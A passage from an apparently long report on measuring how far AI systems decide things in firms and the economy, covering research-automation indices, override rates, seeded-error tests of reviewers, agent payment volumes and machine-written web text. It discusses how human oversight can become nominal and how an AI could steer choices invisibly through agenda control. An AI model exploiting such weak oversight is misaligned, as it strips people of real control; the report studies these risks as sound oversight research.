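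The share of tasks above a threshold can rise quickly even when the underlying change is modest. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally important tasks, all at level 3, and 25 of them need only slightly less human direction to reach level 4. One good model release could raise the "leads" share from 0% to 25%, while the average level rises from 3 to 3.25. Publishing the whole distribution each time would help keep readers from reading too much into the jump.

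The ratings deserve more caution. Epoch AI calls its own first ratings, which covered over sixty research tasks, "quite subjective". Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The effect could be considerable. Suppose 90% of the work is truly at level 3 or 4 and the rater mistakes one in ten level 3 tasks for level 4. A true share of x would then appear as

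x + 0.1 × (90% − x),

so a reported 26% would mean a true share of about 19%. The rise since February would still be large. People could test for such errors by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing the model's answers.

Outsiders can check little of this so far. METR, an evaluation organisation, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations to monitor metrics like these.

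The index is also limited to research tasks, which involve only some of a company's decisions. Claude could lead every experiment at Anthropic while people still chose which models to train, what to release and whom to hire. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking other quantities, including capital's share of research spending and how researchers use their time. A research team that spends its week choosing among AI-written proposals has a different kind of influence from one that spends it reading summaries of finished work, though both might be at level 4.

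Anthropic's monitoring statistics show how much AI's share of the work depends on the unit counted. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. If 5,000 employees had each made 100 decisions a day for 22 working days, they would have made 11 million. AI would then have made about 99% of the decisions, though Anthropic says AI led 26% of its research.

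### A forecast of 15%

The most widely quoted number on this subject is a forecast by Gartner, a research and consulting firm, that agentic AI will make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. Gartner repeated it in a June 2025 press release, *Gartner Predicts Over 40% of Agentic AI Projects Will Be Canceled by End of 2027*.

The release does not define a day-to-day work decision or explain how Gartner arrived at 15%. It cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organisation had invested significantly in agentic AI, and 42% said it had invested conservatively. Answers about investment can't show what share of decisions AI makes in any year, and people who attend a webinar on a technology are probably keener on it than most.

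The starting point of 0% is odd too, because software was already blocking card payments and setting air fares long before 2024. It makes sense only if "agentic AI" excludes those older systems. But then a bank that replaced its old fraud filter with an agent would raise the share without taking any decisions away from people. In the same release, Gartner warned that many vendors were relabelling chatbots and other existing products as agents, and this relabelling would raise the share further. The retailer with the million price changes could pass 15% by number of decisions on its first day with an AI agent, while still being at 2% by money. The forecast is best read as a guess that agents will spread quickly.

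An auditor could collect a better number fairly easily from a willing company. The auditor would list a year's major decisions from board minutes, budgets and the approvals schedule, then draw 200 at random. Two people would separately rate AI's part in each decision, using the documents and interviews with those involved, and compare their ratings. If they put 30 of the 200 at level 4 or above, the estimate would be 15%, with a sampling error of about 5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Repeating this every year with the same definitions would show any large change, and the interviews would reveal choices that the minutes attribute to a manager but that the AI had already made.

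## Testing whether human approval still matters

A company's records can show who approved a decision without showing whether the approval made any difference. Lawmakers still rely on human approval. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions that help tell real oversight from a formality. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and someone must have understood that behaviour and been able to influence it. The furniture owner who signs the AI's plans unread could have influenced them but did not understand them, so she fails the second condition.

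### Who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux's RAND report offers a formal way to describe who has the power to decide. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, and it is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

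- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle a decision
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, or how many people and AI systems they contain

In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows how their membership changes as AI systems replace people.

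| AI seats | AI's share of seats | People only | Mixed | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When AI systems hold two of the five seats, the three people can still decide without them. Once AI systems hold a third seat, they can decide without the people, and the people can no longer decide without them. AI's share of seats rises by 20 points with each added seat, so it doesn't show that the third matters more than the others. The minimal size doesn't show the change either, because it stays at three throughout. It would fall if a firm replaced a committee of five people with a single manager, which is a different kind of loss.

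The threshold also depends on the voting rule. If the five-member committee needs four votes to decide, people can no longer decide alone once AI has two seats, but AI cannot decide alone until it has four. When AI has two or three seats, each side can block the other.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways people can lose power: fewer people take part in decisions, AI systems gain a formal say, or AI shapes which options reach the people who decide. Giving a person's seat to an AI system combines the first two.

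The model also has an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, so nothing can happen without all of its members. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility. But the description also fits a human dictator or a committee of people that requires unanimity, so anyone using it as a warning sign would have to check who belongs to the coalition.

### Nominal members and missing options

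The calculation is easy once we know who the members are, but that can be hard to establish. If one of the three people on the committee always votes as the AI advises, the two AI seats effectively control a majority, even though the table lists no AI-only coalition. Conversely, an AI system that votes as its owner instructs may give a person a second vote. Two AI seats that run on the same model might nearly always agree and so act as a bloc.

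An auditor could use voting records to count how often each person voted against the AI's advice and how often that vote changed the result. A person who never disagrees may be deferring to the AI or may be getting good advice, so the auditor would use these counts to decide whom to examine more closely.

The third route doesn't require AI to have any votes. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C differently. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Different majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If an AI secretary schedules A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If the secretary starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C against A, the final winner is B. The secretary can therefore produce any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes, even though people cast all of them.

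Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026) calls this agenda control and says it would be practically invisible, because people would not know which options AI had excluded. An experiment could make some of it visible. Suppose an AI system draws up shortlists of suppliers for 500 contracts a year, and a committee chooses from them. For 50 contracts picked at random, a person puts one rejected supplier back on the list without telling the committee. If the committee chooses the restored supplier 15 times, the AI's screening was changing the outcome in at least about 30% of contracts, since other rejected suppliers might also have won. The AI may have had good reasons to reject them, but the result would show that much of the choice happened before the committee met.

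This works only for options someone wrote down. To find options the AI never generated, people would have to draft their own lists before seeing the AI's. Boudreaux does this because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him.

### What an override rate can hide

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The first of these, the override rate, is the share of an AI system's recommendations that human reviewers reject or change. It equals

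e × c + (1 − e) × f,

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they reject by mistake. If reviewers never reject correct advice, f is zero and the override rate is just e × c.

| | AI's error rate | Errors caught | Override rate | Errors let through, as a share of all recommendations |
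|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI, careless reviewers | 10% | 30% | 3% | 7% |
| Better AI, careful reviewers | 3.3% | 90% | 3% | 0.3% |

The override rate is about 3% in both cases, but the careless reviewers let through about 20 times as many errors. A reviewer who rejected 3% of recommendations at random, without reading any, would also have a 3% override rate.

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also takes the high rate as a sign that approval can become habitual. According to the website Hyrax, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. They may read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command.

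A change in the override rate over time is ambiguous too. The rate can fall because the AI has improved, because reviewers have stopped paying attention, or because the firm has started sending them easier cases.

### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures the catch rate directly. Testers plant known errors among an AI system's recommendations, let reviewers work as usual, and count how many of the planted errors they catch. If reviewers catch 30% of the planted errors and correctly override 3% of the real recommendations, the AI's real error rate is about 3% ÷ 30%, or 10%. If they catch 90% and still correctly override 3%, the AI's real error rate is about 3.3%. Testers should also include recommendations they know to be correct, to see how often reviewers reject good advice.

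The division works only if the overrides correct errors. According to Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's test blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of requests, and dividing that by 13.6% would suggest that 22% of its commands are dangerous, which is hard to believe. Users must be refusing many commands for other reasons, such as changing their minds. A firm therefore needs to record why reviewers overrode a recommendation.

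A small test is enough to tell careless reviewers from careful ones. With 50 planted errors, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 13 percentage points for a catch rate of 30% and about 8 points for a rate of 90%. Detecting a gradual decline takes a larger test. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 90% to 80%, testers need about 200 planted errors before and 200 after. If they plant one error in every hundred recommendations, each round requires 20,000 reviews. Planting errors more often would reduce that number, but reviewers who keep finding errors are likely to become more alert than usual. Testers also need to spread the errors across many reviewers, since showing all 200 to two people would mostly measure those two people's habits.

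Planted errors must be about as hard to spot as real ones. Almost any reviewer would catch an absurdly wrong invoice total, so catching one is little evidence of careful review. The best source of planted errors is probably mistakes that the AI made and someone discovered later.

The ethical problem is that a reviewer might approve a planted error and somebody might act on it. A finance team can set its software to cancel any planted payment that a reviewer approves. A hospital should use old cases or simulated patients instead of changing the advice for a patient who is waiting for treatment. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags, then tell the screener that the image was a test.

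Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when. Employers should be careful about punishing individuals for missed errors, because people who fear punishment may protect themselves by rejecting good advice. That could raise the catch rate while making decisions worse.

### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary evidence. One of the clearest experiments on it resembles a seeded-error test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

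| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. A radiologist who saw a tool fail on three in ten cases at work might soon stop trusting it.

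An experiment can isolate automation bias better if people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, uses this approach, counting cases in which wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly counted cases in which people switched from their initial identification to a wrong answer after an AI recommendation contradicted them. The rate was 9.0% among the general public (143 cases) and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy (20 cases). Although the cadets were less prone to automation bias, they were apparently just as reluctant as the public to follow correct advice.

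These rates are much lower than the radiologists' errors might lead us to expect, but the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion before settling on an answer, whereas the cadets saw it after committing to one. The cadet study also leaves out errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the AI didn't mention it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, a low override rate may partly reflect the design of the form.

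There is also evidence against a large effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others, all of which had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Many of the studies that found bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and good reason to finish quickly. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about what they would do with bad advice, because a doctor who agrees with correct advice would write much the same note with or without it.

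Because results vary, a firm can't use a catch rate from a published study. It has to test its own reviewers on their own work, ideally both early and late in the day. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

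### Time per review

Time per review is easier to collect than a catch rate, because many systems already log when someone opens a case and when they approve it. The best-known measurement comes from American health insurance. In 2023, ProPublica reported, using internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software first flagged claims where the treatment did not match the listed diagnosis, and doctors could then sign off on the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the software is a simple sorting tool, not AI.

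Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the figure is strong evidence that doctors weren't reviewing these cases individually. A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone did review a case, because a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else. Reviewers also get faster with experience without necessarily becoming careless. The most useful figure is therefore the share of approvals that took less time than anyone would need to read the material. For a 500-word recommendation, a threshold of 30 seconds would be generous to reviewers, since they would have to read 1,000 words a minute to finish in that time.

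### Employees as supervisors

EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reported in October that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of more than 20 companies had found employees moving into supervisory roles. The study, Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), dates from April and drew on interviews from 2023 to 2025 with large firms in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing. It found workers increasingly overseeing and checking tasks that they used to do themselves. At one hospital network, for example, an AI tool drafted replies to patients' messages for doctors and nurses to edit.

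The study describes this shift but doesn't estimate how many workers it affected or how much of their time they spent on supervision. Armstrong and Shah say they often interviewed managers rather than the workers whose jobs had changed. They also found no consistent effect on the skills jobs required. The firms were only beginning to discuss AI agents near the end of the research, so the findings provide little evidence about the agents in use by late 2026.

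The EconoTimes article presents the MIT study only as evidence about work, though its headline could suggest that MIT had measured a loss of influence. People who move into supervision do less of the work, but whether they also lose authority depends on how well they supervise. For example, a doctor who rewrites a bad draft still decides what to tell the patient. The study did not test how well people supervise.

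Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents wears down the skills people need to oversee them. They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators lose practice as machines take over, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. They also cite developers who assumed that code was correct because it had passed automated tests. Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from older forms of automation or short studies, so it supports the existence of the risk better than any particular rate of decline.

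### Whether people could take decisions back

One reply is that people lose nothing by delegating to a system that serves their aims better than they could. In Anthropic's test, for example, the automated classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. Someone who wants to avoid damaging their files might sensibly let the classifier decide. Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product, and testers may care less than users about what a command does, but the gap is very large. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also accepts that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action, and that dependence need not lead to disempowerment.

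The reply depends on people being able to tell whether the system still serves their aims, and to act if it doesn't. Boudreaux gives three reasons why they might be unable to take decisions back: AI systems in control would have to give it up, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many processes could be too costly. He and Moon recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, including whether they still have the expertise and institutional knowledge to do so.

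The most direct evidence would come from a drill. A benefits office that decides 1,000 claims a day with AI could switch the system off for two days and give staff a random selection of claims. If staff decide 250 a day as accurately as before, they could take over a quarter of the work immediately. The office would then need to estimate how long hiring and training people for the rest would take. If the answer is 18 months and claimants can wait only one month, the office cannot take the decisions back in practice, even if its rules allow managers to turn off the AI at any time.

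The drill should use the staff who would actually do the work, and they should not have months to prepare. The office also needs the legal right to leave its supplier, access to its own records, and a budget for the extra staff. For a private firm, returning to human decisions might also raise costs too much for it to compete, as with the hammer maker who would rather keep his workers.

People sometimes take decisions back without a drill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk-assessment tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. They still had the authority and experience to decide cases without the tool. A benefits office whose staff have only ever approved AI decisions may not have that experience. If its staff could decide 250 claims a day in one year's drill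 and only 150 in the next, the office would be losing its ability to resume the work, even if its override rate had stayed at 3%.

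## Measuring what AI systems spend without approval

Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking how much money AI systems spend without human supervision. Spending should be easier to measure than most decisions because each payment leaves a record. But the record usually shows which account paid, not whether a person or an AI system chose the purchase.

Unsupervised AI spending is money spent in transactions that an AI system chose and no person approved individually. The best-documented agent payments, made in a digital currency, came to about $53m between May 2025 and September 2026. AI agents buying from independent sellers probably accounted for only a small part of that.

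### Who chose, and what a person approved

Every purchase involves a choice of seller, item and amount, and an AI system may make all three choices or only one. A person can approve:

- **each payment**, by confirming the order before the money leaves
- **a budget with rules**, such as up to $5,000 a month on office supplies from listed sellers
- **nothing specific**, by giving the AI system an account to use as it sees fit

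Suppose AI systems handle $1m of a company's payments in one month.

| Purchase | Amount | What the AI chose | What people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software renewals | $350,000 | Nothing | The contracts |
| Laptops | $250,000 | Seller and item | Each order |
| Online advertising | $300,000 | Websites, slots and bids | A monthly budget |
| Cloud computing | $90,000 | Type and amount | The supplier and a monthly cap |
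| Data for research | $10,000 | Seller, item and amount | Nothing specific |

The company's "AI spending" could then be any of these:

| Definition | Total |
|---|---|
| An AI system handled the payment | $1,000,000 |
| It also chose the seller, item or amount | $650,000 |
| It chose at least one, and no person approved the payment | $400,000 |
| It chose all three, and no person approved the payment | $310,000 |
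| No person approved the payment or a budget for it | $10,000 |

The $400,000 is unsupervised AI spending as defined above. It includes both an advertising budget that managers may have debated for weeks and an account that nobody watches, so the company should also report how much was spent under budgets ($390,000) and how much under no specific budget ($10,000). If the manager who approves the laptops never reads the orders, the total is closer to $650,000.

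### How agents pay

An AI agent can pay with an ordinary card by typing its owner's card number into a checkout page. The bank's record then looks the same as if the owner had bought the item. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Visa and others have started to build systems that identify agents and replace card numbers with payment tokens. If a bank issues a token for one agent only, it can recognise and limit that agent's payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also lets an agent sign its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can check which agent it is dealing with.

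Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closest to recording the approval level. In the version Google published in September 2025, a user can sign a "cart mandate" for a particular purchase or an "intent mandate" that sets conditions in advance, such as buying two concert tickets for under $200 when they go on sale. A separate payment mandate can show the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present. A statistician with access to these records could sort payments by approval level.

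The most widely used of the new agent protocols is x402, which Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched in May 2025. It takes its name from a web status code, "402 Payment Required", that had gone almost unused since the 1990s. A payment takes four steps:

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price and an address to pay.
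3. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation to transfer the money, usually in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.
4. A company called a facilitator checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the network's fee.

No person approves the payment at any step. The blockchain is public, so anyone can see the two addresses, the amount and the time, but not whether an AI system was involved. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agent registries, an x402 payment on the blockchain looks the same as any other USDC transfer authorised in this way. Researchers therefore have to recognise x402 payments by the facilitators that relay them. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found $772m of authorised transfers on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, but only $44m that came through known x402 facilitators.

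The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, leaves even less public detail. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* explains that an agent can authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and then make many tiny payments without a blockchain record of each. An outsider might learn the limit and the total spent, but not what the agent bought.

### How much money agents move

The most recent detailed count comes from the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs. In *Who's Actually Paying?* (September 2026), Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, worth $52.7m in total, an average of about 26 cents each. American shoppers spent the same total online in about three minutes on the evening of Cyber Monday 2026, at the peak rate of $17.5m a minute given in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

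In October, Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis firm, published a count of over 138 million x402 payments on Base up to September, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Of these, 87% were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. The largest category of purchase was the use of AI models, followed by data and search services. FintecDaily puts the total across all blockchains at more than 165 million payments and $50m. The count is over 30 million lower than Hodge's but the value is nearly the same, which is a good reason to report value before count when most payments are this small.

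### Test traffic, self-dealing and speculation

Most x402 payments on Base could not be shown to have reached an independent seller. Ling and colleagues traced the money in 136.7 million payments between September 2025 and June 2026. They called a payment fictitious if a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop, and internal if the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group of wallets, usually because the same source had funded the paying wallets.

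| | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21% | 54% |
| Internal to a linked group | 64% | 17% |
| Neither shown to be fictitious nor internal | 15% | 29% |

In a November 2025 campaign, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, about a fifth of all payments in the study, and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In one of the internal groups, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent the funder back 98% of the $415,765 it received.

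Such traffic is cheap to produce because the facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. Some of the internal payments may still be legitimate, since a company that holds wallets for its customers might fund all of them from one account, but these payments aren't evidence that agents are buying from independent sellers.

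The amount of genuine commerce is therefore very uncertain. At most $20.3m was not provably fictitious, and only $187,861 could be shown to have reached a service in x402's main public catalogue. The lower figure omits unlisted private services. More recently, x402intel, a small tracking site, found a similar gap. Its *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) could link $32,900 of payments to catalogued sellers over 30 days, while a third party reported $1.24m passing through facilitators.

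Speculation also inflated the totals. Hodge found that much of the volume in late 2025 was consistent with people creating meme tokens, which are novelty digital currencies.

Even a genuine purchase may not involve an AI agent, because anyone can write a simple script that pays through x402. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6m. He then applied a permissive and a strict test for agents. Both required the amounts to be small and to vary. The strict test also required activity over several months and either a public registration as an agent or payments to more than one seller. Of the remaining value, 7.5% passed the permissive test and 0.6% passed the strict one, or roughly $1.9m and $150,000 over the whole period.

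Leaving out scripts is right in principle, since a script that buys the same forecast every morning makes no choices. But Hodge acknowledges that his tests could also leave out single-purpose agents, which might pay the same price each time. Whichever test is more accurate, AI agents were spending very little through x402.

### Retail sales "driven" by AI

Retail figures for AI are thousands of times larger, but they mostly measure purchases that shoppers chose to make themselves. Adobe reported that AI traffic to US shopping sites rose 91% on Cyber Monday 2026 from a year earlier. It defines AI traffic as consumers clicking a link, for example in a chatbot's answer. These visits brought in 103% more revenue per visit than other traffic, perhaps because people who click such a link have often already decided what they want.

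As Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out, Adobe did not publish the share of visits or revenue that came from AI sources. If 2% of visits came from AI, they would have produced about 4% of revenue:

(2 × 2.03) ÷ (2 × 2.03 + 98) ≈ 4%.

Even then, agents might have bought nothing at all.

Salesforce, which sells AI tools to retailers, uses a broader definition. It credited AI and agents with $67bn of sales in the week around Cyber Monday 2025, about 20% of orders worldwide, because they had "influenced" those orders through product recommendations and customer service. The total includes, for example, a jumper that a shopper bought after seeing it under "you may also like". Digiday reports that for 2026 Salesforce forecast $75.8bn of AI-influenced sales, out of total sales of $357bn.

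Surveys give a better idea of how many people let agents buy for them. A Salesforce analyst said in November 2026 that only about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to make a purchase (KTVU, *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*). A survey by the marketing company Klaviyo found that 6% were comfortable using an agent to complete a purchase (Business News This Week, *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue*, 2026). These are shares of people, not of spending. If 8% of shoppers let an agent make one in 50 of their purchases, and they buy as much as everyone else, agents account for 0.16% of purchases. Some of those shoppers will also have confirmed the order themselves.

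Bot traffic doesn't measure what AI systems spend without approval. Bots made up 27% of traffic on shopping sites on Black Friday 2026, according to Salesforce figures in Moneycab's *Salesforce* (2026), but most came from Meta and Google, and a bot that reads a product page doesn't necessarily buy the product.

### Automated trading and advertising

Computers were spending money without individual approval long before anyone sold AI agents. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2016 that high-frequency trading made up roughly 55% of share trading in the US and 40% in Europe. Those figures are old, and they leave out slower forms of algorithmic trading. *Agentic Payments & Settlement*, a blog post by the payment company Nevermined, puts the yearly volume of stablecoins such as USDC at $46 trillion, or $9 trillion without automated trading, which would make about 80% of it automated.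 The research firm eMarketer has estimated that automated systems handle more than 90% of US spending on digital display ads, including some ads sold at prices agreed in advance.

The spending total should exclude securities trading. A trading firm that buys and sells the same $1m of shares 100 times in a day makes $100m of purchases, but it ends the day with its money back and hasn't used up any goods or services. Including such trades would swamp all other spending. Advertising does belong in the total, because the advertiser is paying for a service. It should have its own line under "budget with rules", so that decades-old automation doesn't look like a sudden transfer of spending to AI.

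In both markets, people can keep control of the total while computers make nearly all the individual choices. An advertiser who dislikes the results can cut next month's budget. But a budget protects people only if something enforces it. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400m in about 45 minutes, and the firm's controls did not stop it in time.

Setting a budget also gives people more control over how much they spend than over where the money goes. Suppose 1,000 companies each set an advertising budget of $1m and let similar software select the websites where their ads appear. People have approved the whole $1bn, but the software determines which publishers earn it. If people influence the economy partly by choosing whom to pay, some of that influence has moved to the software, even though no company has exceeded its budget.

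### A record for each payment

EU financial rules offer a model for better records. Since 2018, they have required investment firms to report which person or algorithm was responsible for deciding on each securities trade and, separately, which was responsible for carrying it out. A payment record could use the same approach, with five fields.

| Field | What to record | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
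| Agent tag | Whether an AI system chose the seller, item or amount | Some card and AP2 records identify agents, but x402 records do not |
| Approval level | This payment, a budget with rules, or nothing specific | AP2 mandates could supply it |
| Spending cap | The limit and the period it covers | Wallet and card settings |
| Liable party | The person or firm that answers for the payment | Shops' terms and voluntary registries |
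| Seller type | Whether an AI system also acted for the seller | Small private trackers |

The cap matters because past spending can understate an agent's authority. An agent that spent $10,000 last month under a $1m cap could spend 100 times as much next month without asking anyone.

The liable party needs its own field because a party can be liable for a purchase without having approved it. Digiday reports that Target's terms treat anything an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by the shopper, so the shopper pays for a mistake even if they never saw the order. The problem is more basic on blockchains, where owners can choose whether to register an agent and, as Hodge notes, nobody verifies their claims.

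Payments between two AI systems should be counted separately, because adding them to other spending would count some money twice, just as adding up every firm's sales would overstate GDP. When a company's agent pays a research agent $10 for a report, and $6 of that goes to a data agent, the payments total $16 but the company spent only $10. If one firm owns all three agents, the count should be zero because the money never left the firm. A rising total after these corrections could be an early sign of the economy Kulveit and colleagues worry about, in which AI-run businesses increasingly serve each other.

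The available figures are tiny and uncertain. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, an unverified tracker, listed 413,569 jobs that agents had done for other agents on Base, and about $1.0m settled between agents in total. It could match only 1.5% of the paying addresses it tracks to a named agent.

Self-reported tags would also need checking, because companies might label ordinary traffic as agentic to attract investors, or hide agents from shops that block them. An auditor could sample 500 payments tagged as human and ask the account holders whether a person or an agent chose each one. If agents had chosen ten, about 2% of payments tagged as human would belong in the AI total. The foundation that Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe were setting up in April 2026 is the natural place to agree on a tag for x402. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money*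 (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and American Express among those joining.

No statistics office or payments regulator appears to publish AI agents' spending by approval level, the total of their spending caps, or payments between AI systems excluding transfers within a firm. Banks and card networks could probably calculate part of the first two from records they already hold. Calculating the third would require knowing who owns the agents on both sides of each payment.

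## Estimating how much published text is machine-made

A web page usually carries no record of who or what wrote it, so researchers have to judge from the wording. Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking the proportion of widely consumed content that comes mainly from AI. Most available data measure something simpler, AI's share of the text people and companies publish, whether or not anyone reads it.

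The most thorough estimate so far is that about 24% of longer web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Other recent figures range from 9% of American newspaper articles to half of new online articles in English. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a much higher forecast from a 2022 Europol report, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, though that figure was not limited to text.

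### Defining machine-made text

Text can be machine-made to different degrees. A garden centre's page about pruning roses might be:

- **fully generated**, if the owner asks a chatbot for the page and publishes the answer
- **AI-edited**, if she writes a draft and has AI rewrite it
- **AI-assisted**, if AI suggests some topics and she writes every sentence herself

The prevalence of machine-made text, meaning its true share of all published text, depends on whether the researcher counts text that mixes AI and human writing. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 newspaper articles through a detector. It labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as mixed, so the share is about 5%, or 9% with mixed articles included. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many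 articles are no longer purely human or purely AI.

No detector can reliably find pages where AI supplied only ideas, because ideas leave little trace in the wording. (Some detectors label partly AI-written text "AI-assisted", but that is closer to what this report calls AI-edited text.) Conversely, if the owner dictates 20 things she has learned about roses and AI turns them into a page, a detector will probably flag it, though everything useful in it came from her. The machine-made share therefore tracks participation, meaning who does the writing, and is weak evidence about who decides what to say.

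Detectors also differ in what they count as machine-made, so choosing a detector partly means choosing a definition. Open Pangram, a freely available detector from the company Pangram, was trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since AI text tends to be more predictable. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested both on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with AI. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars 34%.

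### Choosing a population and drawing a sample

Nobody has a list of every web page, so researchers sample from archives. They usually use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that takes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month. A researcher can study every page in a snapshot (a stock) or only recently published pages (a flow).

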